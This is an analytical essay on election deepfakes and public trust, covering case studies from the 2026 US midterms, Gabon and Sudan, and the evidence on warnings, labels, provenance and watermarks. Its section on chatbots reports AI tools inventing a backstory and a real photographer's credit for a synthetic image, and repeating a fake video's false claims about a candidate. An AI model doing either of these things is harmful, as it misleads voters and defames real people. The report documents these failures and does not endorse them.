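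The attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, which limits the damage they could have done. If all 25,000 had reached different people who planned to vote, and one in twenty had stayed home as a result, the calls would have kept 1,250 people from voting, about 1% of turnout. Biden beat Phillips by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if everyone the calls reached had stayed home.

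Blizovsky is right that we can't tell from the call alone how many people stayed home. But a better estimate is possible, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. Someone with the list of numbers Kramer's callers dialed could match it to those records and compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar registered voters who got no call. The comparison would be imperfect, since Kramer did not choose the numbers at random.

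There is good evidence from New Hampshire that people encountered synthetic media and heard about them, but no evidence that they became less sure of content or judged it more by party. If the episode did make Democrats more wary, it gave them a reason to doubt messages from their own party, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

### Romania, December 2024

Romania's 2024 presidential election differs from these two cases, though people often list it with them. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. The court's ruling mentioned artificial intelligence, but the intelligence reports behind it described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers who had promoted him. Such promotion works just as well with genuine videos, and it gives voters a reason to doubt how popular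 a candidate really is rather than whether a recording of him is real.

### How many AI advertisements ran in the 2026 midterms

After the 2024 elections, many researchers thought the fears had been excessive. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the predicted large effects of generative AI did not happen that year and that traditional influences mattered more. Precautions may also explain the calm. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers who tested the liar's dividend, told PolitiFact that early attention from advocates, governments and researchers had mattered, and some platforms had introduced disclosure rules. If precautions do explain it, 2024 is a poor guide to an election in which campaigns use AI openly and on a large scale, as they did in 2026.

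The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, published its first running totals in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May and the next in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) in September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the October count. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) summarized a total that the journalism institute Poynter published after the vote.

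| Published in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| November 12 | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. Even allowing for better detection, the growth is very large.

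The count of 164 ads includes any ad that someone generated or enhanced with AI. That can mean a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage, an example given in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). A reader who assumes all 164 are forged recordings of candidates will overestimate how often voters encountered a deepfake.

The totals are also too low. The researchers find ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals, so they can miss a subtle ad without a label. Labeled ads are easier to find, so the true share with a disclaimer was probably below 27%. The fall from 48% in May to 27% in October may partly reflect a more thorough search.

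Republican sponsors' higher overall ad spending does not fully explain why they accounted for most AI ads. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, all ads for Republicans cost $267 million and all ads for Democrats cost $196 million, according to the group's *2026 Elections* (2026). Republicans therefore had about 58% of that spending, compared with 88% of spending on AI ads through October 11.

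The 90% in the last row may not be comparable with the figures above it. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from sponsors who were not Republican. If that number had stayed the same, Republicans would have needed about 200 new ads in about three weeks, for a total of 420, to reach 90%. More likely, the last count used a different method, or the 90% refers to money.

### The Paxton–Talarico advertisement

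The best-known example comes from the Texas Senate race. By May, Citizens for Sanity had posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Ken Paxton's own ad followed in September. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes how an artificial Talarico in that ad rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders and illustrates it with a portrait of himself wearing a crown.

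The Talarico video is easy to identify as synthetic, and its scene with the Bible was obviously invented. But the words were altered versions of real remarks, so a viewer could know that the video was fake and still not know whether Talarico had said what he says in it. Anyone who asked Texans only whether the video was real would not have learned whether they thought he had said those things.

Fakes like this may work without creating any doubt. Schiff told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *假作真时真亦假* (2026), that about half of the political deepfakes his team had analyzed from the 2024 American election were closer to art than to imitation. He also said that obviously synthetic content can still affect beliefs and behavior. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly told Walker that people may keep their bad feeling about a politician even when they know the scene is fake. If so,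 the ad worked like a hostile cartoon, and if the gap between the parties widened, that would not be evidence about the effects of doubt.

Ad spending is a poor guide to how many people saw Paxton's video. Between September 8 and 27, his campaign spent almost nothing on ads, apart from about $800,000 that it coordinated with the Republican Party, yet the video attracted national news coverage. In the same period, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $112 million on ads in the race, about four fifths of the spending on AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found nationwide over the whole election cycle.

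Viewers learned that the attack was synthetic mainly from its target, Talarico, who also told them which party to blame. He said that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes an advertisement in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

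Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. But Paxton's defeat doesn't show that his ad had no effect, just as Fico's victory doesn't show that the Slovak recording worked. In early August, a month before Paxton's ad, a poll that Walker links to gave Talarico a slim lead. He might have won by more without the ad, or the ad might have helped him because voters dislike AI in campaigns, as Democrats had hoped and Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought possible. Republicans also lost many other races, so a comparison would have to separate the ad's effect from that of a bad year for the party.

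The figures published so far cover advertisements and money. A month after the vote, no published study seems to have compared voters who saw AI ads with similar voters who did not.

In a survey before the vote, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. The objection must have crossed party lines. Even if Republicans were only 45% of the sample and everyone who did not object was a Republican, about 89% of Republicans would have objected. But people may apply the principle less strictly to an ad that helps their own side. Testing this would require showing supporters of both parties the same kind of fake about a Democrat and about a Republican.

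The evidence from the midterms is therefore strong for the first link but thin for the later ones. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, warned Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, but he was not reporting a measured effect. National polls showed no collapse of trust that September, although much of the year's spending on AI ads came later.

If pollsters find that Democrats in 2026 suspected Republican ads of being synthetic more often than Republicans did, that would not by itself show a retreat to in-group trust. About 178 of the 220 AI ads in the October count came from Republican sponsors and about 26 from Democratic ones, so a viewer of either party who knew this could reasonably be more suspicious of a Republican ad. If Republicans who knew it were also more suspicious of those ads, viewers in both parties were using a sensible rule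 of thumb. Party loyalty would be the better explanation if only Democrats were more suspicious, provided Republicans had heard just as much about who was making the fakes.

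## Judging disputes in which real recordings are called fake

Voters who have learned to suspect campaign videos may also reject genuine ones, especially if someone gives them an excuse. These disputes are harder to assess than the fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire, because a real recording has no forger who could confess. Analysts can only report that they found no signs of manipulation, and a skeptic can reply that the fake was too good for them to detect.

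A forensic report that finds no traces of forgery is still evidence that a recording is genuine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that analysts find traces of forgery in 70% of deepfakes and mistakenly find them in 10% of genuine recordings. They will find nothing in 30% of deepfakes and 90% of genuine recordings, so a clean result is three times as likely if the recording is genuine. Someone who thought the recording was equally likely to be genuine or fake should now be 75% sure that it is genuine. Someone who thought it had only a 20% chance of being genuine should move to 43%, and can still reasonably think it is probably fake.

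A denial is weak evidence that a recording is fake, because denials are easy to make. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) points out that calling a recording fake takes no technology at all. If 80% of people caught on genuine recordings deny them, and 90% of people targeted by fakes do, a denial should lower someone's confidence that a recording is genuine from 50% to 47%, while silence should raise it from 50% to 67%. Silence is only weak evidence that a recording is real, because some innocent people keep quiet to avoid spreading a fake.

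A reasonable first step is to check what independent analysts found about the recording and what evidence exists outside it. The next questions are who called the recording fake, what they stood to gain, and which audiences believed them. If the audiences split by party or faction, it also matters whether they already disagreed about the person in the recording before it appeared.

### Gabon, 2018 and 2019

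Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, fell ill on October 24, 2018, at an economic forum in Saudi Arabia. His spokesman said that doctors had diagnosed "severe fatigue". Rumors of a stroke or a coma soon spread on social media, and Gulf Times' *In Gabon questions surge over absent president* traced them to the official silence and to memories of the secrecy around the death of his father, Omar Bongo, in 2009. In November the Constitutional Court amended the constitution to provide for a president who was "temporarily unavailable", as DW reported. The government did not admit that he had suffered a stroke until December 9. (Some later accounts date the stroke to August, which doesn't fit the reports from that autumn.)

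Before the government released President Bongo's New Year's address on December 31, Gabonese people had seen only one photograph and two silent videos of him since his stroke. He recorded the address in Rabat, Morocco, where he was recuperating, according to CGTN Africa's *Gabon’s president gives video address for first time since stroke*. A spokesman called the speech proof that Bongo had fully recovered, while three opposition leaders asked for an independent medical team to examine him.

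Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the two previous elections, was the best-known person to call the video a deepfake. He told Mother Jones (*The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video*, 2019) that Bongo's eyes moved out of sync with his jaw. Other critics noticed that the president blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, and that his speech had changed. But Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who also thought the government was hiding how ill Bongo was, believed that the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences. If a stroke and a deepfake would both make a face look stiff, stiffness does little to show which explanation is right.

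Experts at first gave no definite verdict on whether the video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, was a deepfake. In March 2019 Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Mother Jones that something did not look right, while the detection company Deeptrace did not believe that the video was a deepfake. That September, Deeptrace researchers Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

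Bongo also appeared in public in 2019, which disproved the rumor that he was dead but did not prove that the December recording was genuine. Julie Owono, who runs the digital rights group Internet Without Borders, said in a later interview that experts still had not ruled out a deepfake. The evidence suggests that the video is a genuine recording of a sick man, but it isn't conclusive.

On January 7, 2019, a week after the address, soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a "national restoration council". People often cite the case because of this coup attempt. MIT Technology Review concluded that the mere idea of deepfakes had sped up the unraveling of a precarious situation, and Schiff and colleagues wrote that the deepfake allegation had helped spur the attempt.

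The soldiers' own words suggest that they believed the video was real. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to DW. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes another part of their statement, which condemned those putting on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". This complaint implies that they thought the man on screen was Bongo. If they had thought the video was a deepfake, they would probably have said so, since a forged video of the president would have been a far better excuse for a coup.

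Owono, however, said in The Ballot's *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears* that the soldiers claimed not to recognize the man on television as Bongo. The statement quoted at the time deserves more weight than her recollection in an interview a year or more later, but her account is a reason not to dismiss the deepfake rumor completely.

The video gave the soldiers a reason to act, or at least a reason to give in public, that they would not have had if Bongo had looked healthy. But the doubts it "reinforced" were already two months old. The Egmont Institute describes a power vacuum in the president's absence and reports of rivalry between his half-brother, who ran the intelligence service, and his chief of staff. Bongo's narrow re-election in 2016 had also ended in allegations of fraud and deadly violence. Even so, the plotters seem to have been an isolated group, as The Global Observatory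 notes, and the government arrested their leader within hours.

It is harder to say how the Gabonese public divided, since nobody seems to have polled them about the video. Mother Jones reports that some people found it reassuring and that the president's critics did not. This split looks political, though the critics disagreed about whether the video was a deepfake.

The critics also had reasons for doubt unrelated to loyalty. The government had described the president's stroke as fatigue, so it was sensible to discount its next statement about his health. It then acted as if it had something to hide. According to Internet Without Borders, it blocked news sites that questioned Bongo's condition, and a French radio correspondent lost his accreditation after reporting on how the president looked at a parade in August 2019. *Controversy over health of Gabon’s Bongo will persist* (2019) adds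 that the authorities stifled attempts to have an independent doctor assess him. An examination would have done more than any forensic analysis to settle the politically important question of whether he could govern.

Bongo's opponents also gained from the uncertainty. Adler (2019) followed activists who trolled him from abroad with tweets and videos that exploited it. Some of the people who spread the deepfake story may therefore have found it useful without believing it.

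### Sudan's war

Researchers have at least some data on how the public reacted in Sudan, where the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Eilaf Mohamed compared replies to two posts on X. In one, from March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a recording in which Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. The fact-checking organization Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. In the other, from July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of himself and other politicians was an AI fake, but investigators found that it was authentic.

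Mohamed coded whether the writers of the most-liked replies to each post trusted what it said. They rejected Gould's post in 82.1% of 106 replies and Ardol's in 91.4% of 105. Only two people (1.9%) believed Ardol.

Mohamed then gave each rejecting reply up to three labels for the reasons behind it. The study reports each reason as a share of all labels, and the percentages fit totals of 146 labels for Gould's post and 128 for Ardol's. If no reply got the same label twice, one can work out how many replies mentioned each reason:

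| Reason in the replies that rejected the post | Gould's post, fake recording (87 replies) | Ardol's post, real recording (96 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the person who posted | 54 (62%) | 21 (22%) |
| Whether AI made the recording | 15 (17%) said it was fake | 45 (47%) said it was not |
| Facts that did not fit | 28 (32%) | 9 (9%) |
| Support for the person recorded | 22 (25%) | not used |
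| Accepted the recording, rejected the caption | 24 (28%) | not used |
| Demand that the politician answer for his words | not used | 30 (31%) |

The figures for Gould's post understate how many people it fooled. The 82.1% who "distrusted" it include 24 people who objected only to what Gould said about the recording. One of them argued that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings Burhan mentioned. Together with the 10 people who trusted the post, up to 34 of the 106 (32%) seem to have accepted a synthetic voice as real, while only 15 called it fake.

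People who replied to Ardol paid more attention to the recording itself, pointing to overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not yet produce. That reasoning happened to be right in 2023, but it depends on what AI can't do, so it will mislead people as the software improves.

Mohamed concludes that motivated reasoning and judgments about the source mattered more than skill at spotting AI. The table supports the point about the source, at least for the fake. Motivated reasoning is harder to establish. Mohamed's label for distrust of the source covers people who accused Gould of taking money from the paramilitaries, which an army supporter might do out of loyalty. It also covers people who said he knew nothing about Sudan or had not checked his facts, which anyone might sensibly say. Open support for Burhan or his side, the clearest sign of allegiance, appears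 in only a quarter of the rejecting replies.

The study also did not record which side each commenter supported, so it can't show whether the two sides judged the same recording differently. It can't separate good judgment from hostility either. Most commenters rejected the post's claim in both cases, and the claim was wrong both times, so people who simply disliked Gould and Ardol would have scored the same as people who listened carefully. A post that told the truth about a genuine recording would help to tell them apart. Mohamed's original design included one, but the results cover only the other two. Mohamed acknowledges that comments are an indirect measure of belief and that people who comment may be more political than people who only read.

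Ardol's denial failed, but in another case Sudanese people rejected genuine recordings without any denial from the man in them. Early in the war, army supporters spread the story that Hemedti was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. Prominent politicians said the story was true, although deepfake detection did not support it. Ardol alluded to it in his defense, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased".

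Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumor. Among 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 52.6% believed the video was real. The other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure, although he was alive. About a third of those surveyed said the news of his death made them happy. Mohamed suggests that some people saw his death as deserved punishment, and that others hoped it would end the war. People with that hope had a motive to doubt the video even if they were not on the army's side.

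The rumor may not have depended on deepfakes either. People who rejected the footage also said that Hemedti had a twin, that a lookalike had replaced him, or that he was a humanoid robot. If nobody had heard of deepfakes, some of them would probably have believed the twin story instead. Mohamed also found that AI-generated disinformation was still rare in Sudanese feeds, so doubt about the footage can't have come mainly from seeing fakes.

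### A minister's denial and a president's concession

In June 2019 a sex tape that allegedly showed a Malaysian cabinet minister with an aide to a rival minister began circulating. Ajder and colleagues report that the aide said the video was real and the authorities then arrested him. The minister, his supporters and the prime minister said it was a realistic deepfake made to ruin him. International experts found no sign of manipulation.

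Same-sex activity is illegal in Malaysia, so the minister would have had to deny the video whether or not it was real. The experts' finding that it was not a deepfake doesn't establish who is in it, because an unaltered video can still show a lookalike.

In this case, the people who took sides in public did so largely by faction. But a prime minister has reasons to defend a member of his cabinet whatever he privately thinks of the tape. His statement doesn't show what Malaysian voters believed, and Ajder and colleagues give no figures on that.

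The other case concerns Donald Trump's concession speech after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. *The Deepfake Danger Is Less About the Videos Themselves*, a Pixel Envy blog post that quotes a WIRED article, reports that conspiracy theorists and right-wing supporters dismissed the speech as a deepfake. Trump had not denied anything, so no politician was benefiting from a liar's dividend. His supporters called the recording fake because they did not want it to be true.

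Their reaction fits the claim about trusting one's own side less well than it first seems. People who relied on their party's leader to tell them what was true would have accepted his speech. These supporters presumably rejected it to defend their belief that he had won. Democrats had no such reason to doubt it, so a gap between the parties in a poll could simply have reflected who liked the election result.

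WIRED did not estimate how many supporters thought the speech was a deepfake. It could have written the same report about a few hundred vocal accounts or several million people.

### Field cases and experiments compared

Ardol's failure roughly fits the American experiments, in which false claims of fakery raised support after written reports of a scandal but mostly not after video. His case can't confirm that result, though. When a denial lowered belief in a scandal in those experiments, it did so by less than ten percentage points. A shift of that size among the thousands who read Ardol's post and never replied would not show up in 105 popular replies, most of them from people eager to criticize him.

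In the Gabon, Hemedti and concession speech cases, someone other than the person in the recording called it fake. The closest experiment is the Dutch one, in which a false fact-check labeled a genuine video of Frans Timmermans a deepfake and made it less credible. The field cases are consistent with that result, since some people believed the accusations. But none had a comparison group that had not heard the accusation, so it is impossible to tell whether the effect was larger or smaller than in the Dutch experiment.

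The difference in circumstances probably matters more than the type of recording. Participants in the experiments read one story and one reply about politicians they had little stake in. Gabonese viewers had heard little they could trust about their president for two months, and Sudanese viewers were living through a war in which both sides spread propaganda. An accusation of fakery may have more effect where official sources have already lost credibility and nobody independent can check. Two countries are too few to establish that, but a researcher could test it by first telling half the participants that the source of a recording had misled them before.

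Famous cases also give a distorted picture of how often denials work. Farid told Mother Jones that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries, whom he did not name, had asked him to analyze videos that seemed to show them in compromising sexual situations. A politician who learns privately that the video is genuine has no reason to publish the result, and journalists abroad seldom report a denial that nobody at home believed.

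The experiments remain the better evidence on whether acceptance follows party, because they asked supporters of both parties the same questions. After a denial, the partisan gap in support for the politician grew slightly, but the gap in belief did not. Among field studies, the Beam Reports survey comes closest to allowing the same comparison. If its 378 viewers were split evenly between army supporters and everyone else, it could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share who doubted the videos of Hemedti. A difference that large would suggest loyalty to a side. If people who wanted the war to end doubted the videos just as much as army supporters did, hope would be a better explanation than loyalty.

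## Choosing a response that restores trust without adding suspicion

In the Beam Reports survey, nearly half of the viewers distrusted or doubted genuine footage of Hemedti, and more warnings about deepfakes would hardly have helped them. Measures against fakes can also lower belief in genuine recordings, so a good measure has to improve the ability to tell real recordings from fake ones among supporters of both parties.

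As a made-up example, suppose a warning cuts belief in fake clips from 40% to 30% and belief in genuine clips from 80% to 65%. Fewer people now believe the fakes, but discernment, the gap between belief in genuine and fake clips, has fallen from 40 points (80 − 40) to 35 (65 − 30).

The warning does more damage when genuine clips far outnumber fakes. Without it, someone who sees 95 genuine clips and 5 fakes makes about 21 mistakes, rejecting 19 genuine clips and believing 2 fakes. With it, she makes about 35, because she rejects 33 genuine clips.

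The average also doesn't show whether the effect differs between the parties. A 15-point average drop in belief in genuine clips could be a 30-point drop among supporters of the party the clips embarrass and none among the others.

### Warnings

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments testing a general warning placed above a video. The warning said that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said, but it did not say whether that video was fake.

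In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the genuine recording by 0.73. The difference was not statistically significant, so the warning may not have made people worse at telling the videos apart, but it did not make them better.

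The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". All 1,925 participants knew his party.

| Is the video a deepfake? | Fake speech, no warning | Fake speech, warning | Genuine Romney clip, no warning | Genuine Romney clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
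| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |

The warning led about ten more people in 100 to call the Romney clip a deepfake and left slightly fewer undecided. A researcher who counted only undecided answers would have concluded that the warning reduced doubt. The warning also changed what people believed about Romney, as the share who correctly answered that he had once supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points.

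Ternovski and colleagues chose the Romney clip because it contradicted what viewers knew about his party, so viewers had some reason to suspect it. A less surprising clip might have lost less credibility. In the first experiment, the genuine and fake versions contained the same words from the same actor, so only visual flaws could give the fake away. A warning that prompted people to check other sources could not have helped.

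These experiments can't show whether a warning affects Republicans and Democrats differently. Ternovski and colleagues had planned to look for motivated reasoning, but by the time they ran the second experiment, Republicans had become divided over Romney.

A more specific warning worked little better. In the experiment reported in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (*Royal Society Open Science*), people watched four genuine videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only genuine videos. Among those told in advance that at least one video was a deepfake, just 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

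Some viewers could evidently use the warning, even though the overall 21.6% is close to the 20% expected from picking one video in five at random. If everybody picked at least one video, then slightly more than half picked exactly one, and about 40% of those chose correctly. Many other viewers marked genuine videos as fake, and the words "at least one" may have encouraged them to.

### Training

Training tries to give people a basis for judging images other than alarm. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans. Two lessons were texts about common flaws in AI images, such as inconsistent lighting, one with example pictures and one without. The others were a game of finding the flaws, practice on a series of images with feedback after each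 one, and a text on how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images.

The lessons improved people's recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real ones. With about 200 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a drop in trust smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Geissler and colleagues note that earlier lessons with deepfake-specific tips had helped people spot fakes but made them worse at recognizing real images. A newsroom or school that writes its own lessons therefore can't assume they will help people spot fakes without making them doubt real images.

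Lessons on spotting flaws in deepfakes go out of date as the flaws disappear. The Sudanese commenters who expected AI to get slang wrong were relying on a clue that could also go out of date. Practice with feedback may stay useful longer if a teacher keeps replacing old images with new ones.

Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, tested inoculation, which means preparing people for a deceptive technique before they meet it. Participants got a passive lesson, an active one or none, and then saw a political deepfake that either supported or opposed their own view. In *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, Zhang, the lead researcher, reports that both text and interactive games made people better at spotting fakes. But the study included no genuine videos, so we would see the same result if the lessons had only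 made people more suspicious.

One finding is that people who saw a deepfake that opposed their view came to agree more with its false message. If they trusted only their own side, they should have dismissed it. But they may have had more room to move toward the message than people who already agreed with it.

### Labels

A label applies to one item, so it should cause less suspicion of everything else than a general warning does. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies in which warnings on disputed posts modestly lowered people's belief in those posts and willingness to share them. But when only some posts carried a warning, the others gained credibility, even after researchers explained the labeling policy. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

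Some of the extra trust that viewers place in unlabeled clips is reasonable. Suppose 10 of 100 clips are fake and a platform labels 6 of the fakes. Only 4 of the remaining 94 clips are fake, so an unlabeled clip has about a 4% chance of being fake instead of 10%. Viewers who trust unlabeled clips more are right on average, but they are also more likely to believe the 4 fakes the platform missed.

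It is less reasonable to treat an AI label as a judgment of whether a story is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But the labels also had side effects. Participants believed a false claim more readily if its picture was human-made, and they doubted a true claim more if its picture carried a label. *Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes labels that describe how an item was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing those posts.

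The American Prospect (2026) describes a campaign video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which a synthetic James Talarico reads his own old social media posts, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. Viewers who miss the label may think he made the recording, while those who notice it may think he never wrote the posts, although he did. A useful label would explain that the video is synthetic but the posts are real.

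Even a prominent label leaves some of a fake's influence in place. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Spearing and colleagues made one political and one nonpolitical deepfake, along with genuine videos using the same scripts. They showed a warning by itself for at least five seconds, far longer than most people look at a label, yet its effect was modest and the deepfakes still influenced viewers. The warning worked better in one experiment when they presented the person in the deepfake as highly credible, which is where an undetected fake could do the most harm. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but these results suggest that disclosure will solve only part of the problem.

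A platform also has to decide which items to label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of what users think of AI labels, covers three methods in its discussion guide, including self-disclosure and automatic detection. Self-disclosure relies on users to declare their own AI content, but some won't, and others may declare it falsely. Automatic detection runs a detector on everything. Suppose 2% of a million uploads are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine items. The platform will correctly label 18,000 fakes and wrongly label 9,800 genuine items, so 35% of its labels will be wrong. If a genuine clip damages a politician, a wrong label supports a false denial and appears to come from a neutral party.

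### Provenance records

A provenance record lets an honest source show where a file came from. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. Under this standard, a camera or editing program writes a list of statements about the file, such as which device made it, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The program then signs the list cryptographically and ties it to the file, so software can detect later tampering.

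According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Leica sold the first consumer camera that attaches records of origin to its photos in October 2023. But using the records is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them out, so a missing record is not evidence that a file is fake. If viewers treat it as evidence, they will come to doubt most genuine footage. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls for research into how people respond to a mix of files with and without records.

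A surviving provenance record doesn't prove that the scene is genuine either, since a camera will sign footage of actors. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity. The standard guarantees only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file, not that two checking programs will agree. If they disagreed about a politician's recording, each side could cite the result it preferred.

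Watermarks are part of the image or sound itself, so they survive some changes that remove an attached record. Google's SynthID embeds markers that people can't perceive but Google's software can detect. In January 2026 a White House account posted a photograph of a protester, altered to show her crying. When The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the image, it at first reported markers showing that Google's AI tools had been used to alter it, but its later answers were inconsistent.

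Lawmakers are trying to make such checks routine. The California State Assembly describes a plan to label AI content as fake and much real content as real, and to display the labels prominently. Since August 2, 2026, California has required large AI providers to offer the public a free tool for detecting their own output. That month, the online publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers. Seven seemed to have no such tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

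Cooperation between companies may help. In May, Indicator reported that OpenAI was adopting Google's SynthID, which lets one tool recognize images from both companies. But EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, notes that OpenAI's detector handles only still images and audio, so it can't yet check a campaign video.

### Asking a chatbot

Many voters won't look for a detection tool, but they may ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, searched for information with them.

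The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. It first presented six of them with false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, and Ahmed reports that all six rejected the claims, even under pressure. However, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the center's finding that half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

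The researchers then used AI tools to make fake election evidence, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Every tool produced convincing fakes, and most of the chatbots failed to recognize them. The center's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix in an interview that some chatbots invented a backstory for a synthetic image and credited the image to a real photographer.

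Gemini did better at spotting AI-generated images after California's law took effect, because it read the hidden data in the file. It also told users that this data was only one piece of evidence. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in October that most chatbots still weren't checking for the labels the law requires. The law also lets each company use a label format that other companies' tools can't read.

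That month, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image-making test on six generators and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

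The recognition test used only fakes, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have passed it. A study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in Columbia Journalism Review, instead gave seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by news agency photojournalists and asked them to confirm that each was real and to identify where and when it was taken. They often got the answers wrong.

Chatbots could pass the test on parties and still fail the one on discernment by giving Democrats and Republicans the same wrong answer, such as that the fake ballot-stuffing picture is real. Something similar nearly happened in Texas. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated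 the video's claims, so a voter who checked it could have found what looked like independent confirmation.

### Whom each side believes

Viewers judge whoever issues a label or correction as they judge any other source. Suppose a fact-checker calls 80% of fakes fake and wrongly calls 10% of genuine recordings fake. A viewer who accepts those rates and thinks a clip embarrassing a Democrat is equally likely to be real or fake should be 89% sure it is fake after the fact-checker says so. A Republican who also starts at 50%, but believes the fact-checker protects Democrats and would call 60% of genuine clips like this one fake, should be only 57% sure. The fact-check would leave two viewers who initially agreed 32 points apart.

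Neither viewer has reasoned badly, so better reasoning would not resolve their disagreement. The Republican may be wrong about the fact-checker, but he would need evidence about its record to find out. Zhang notes that people accept or reject fact-checks according to their political beliefs.

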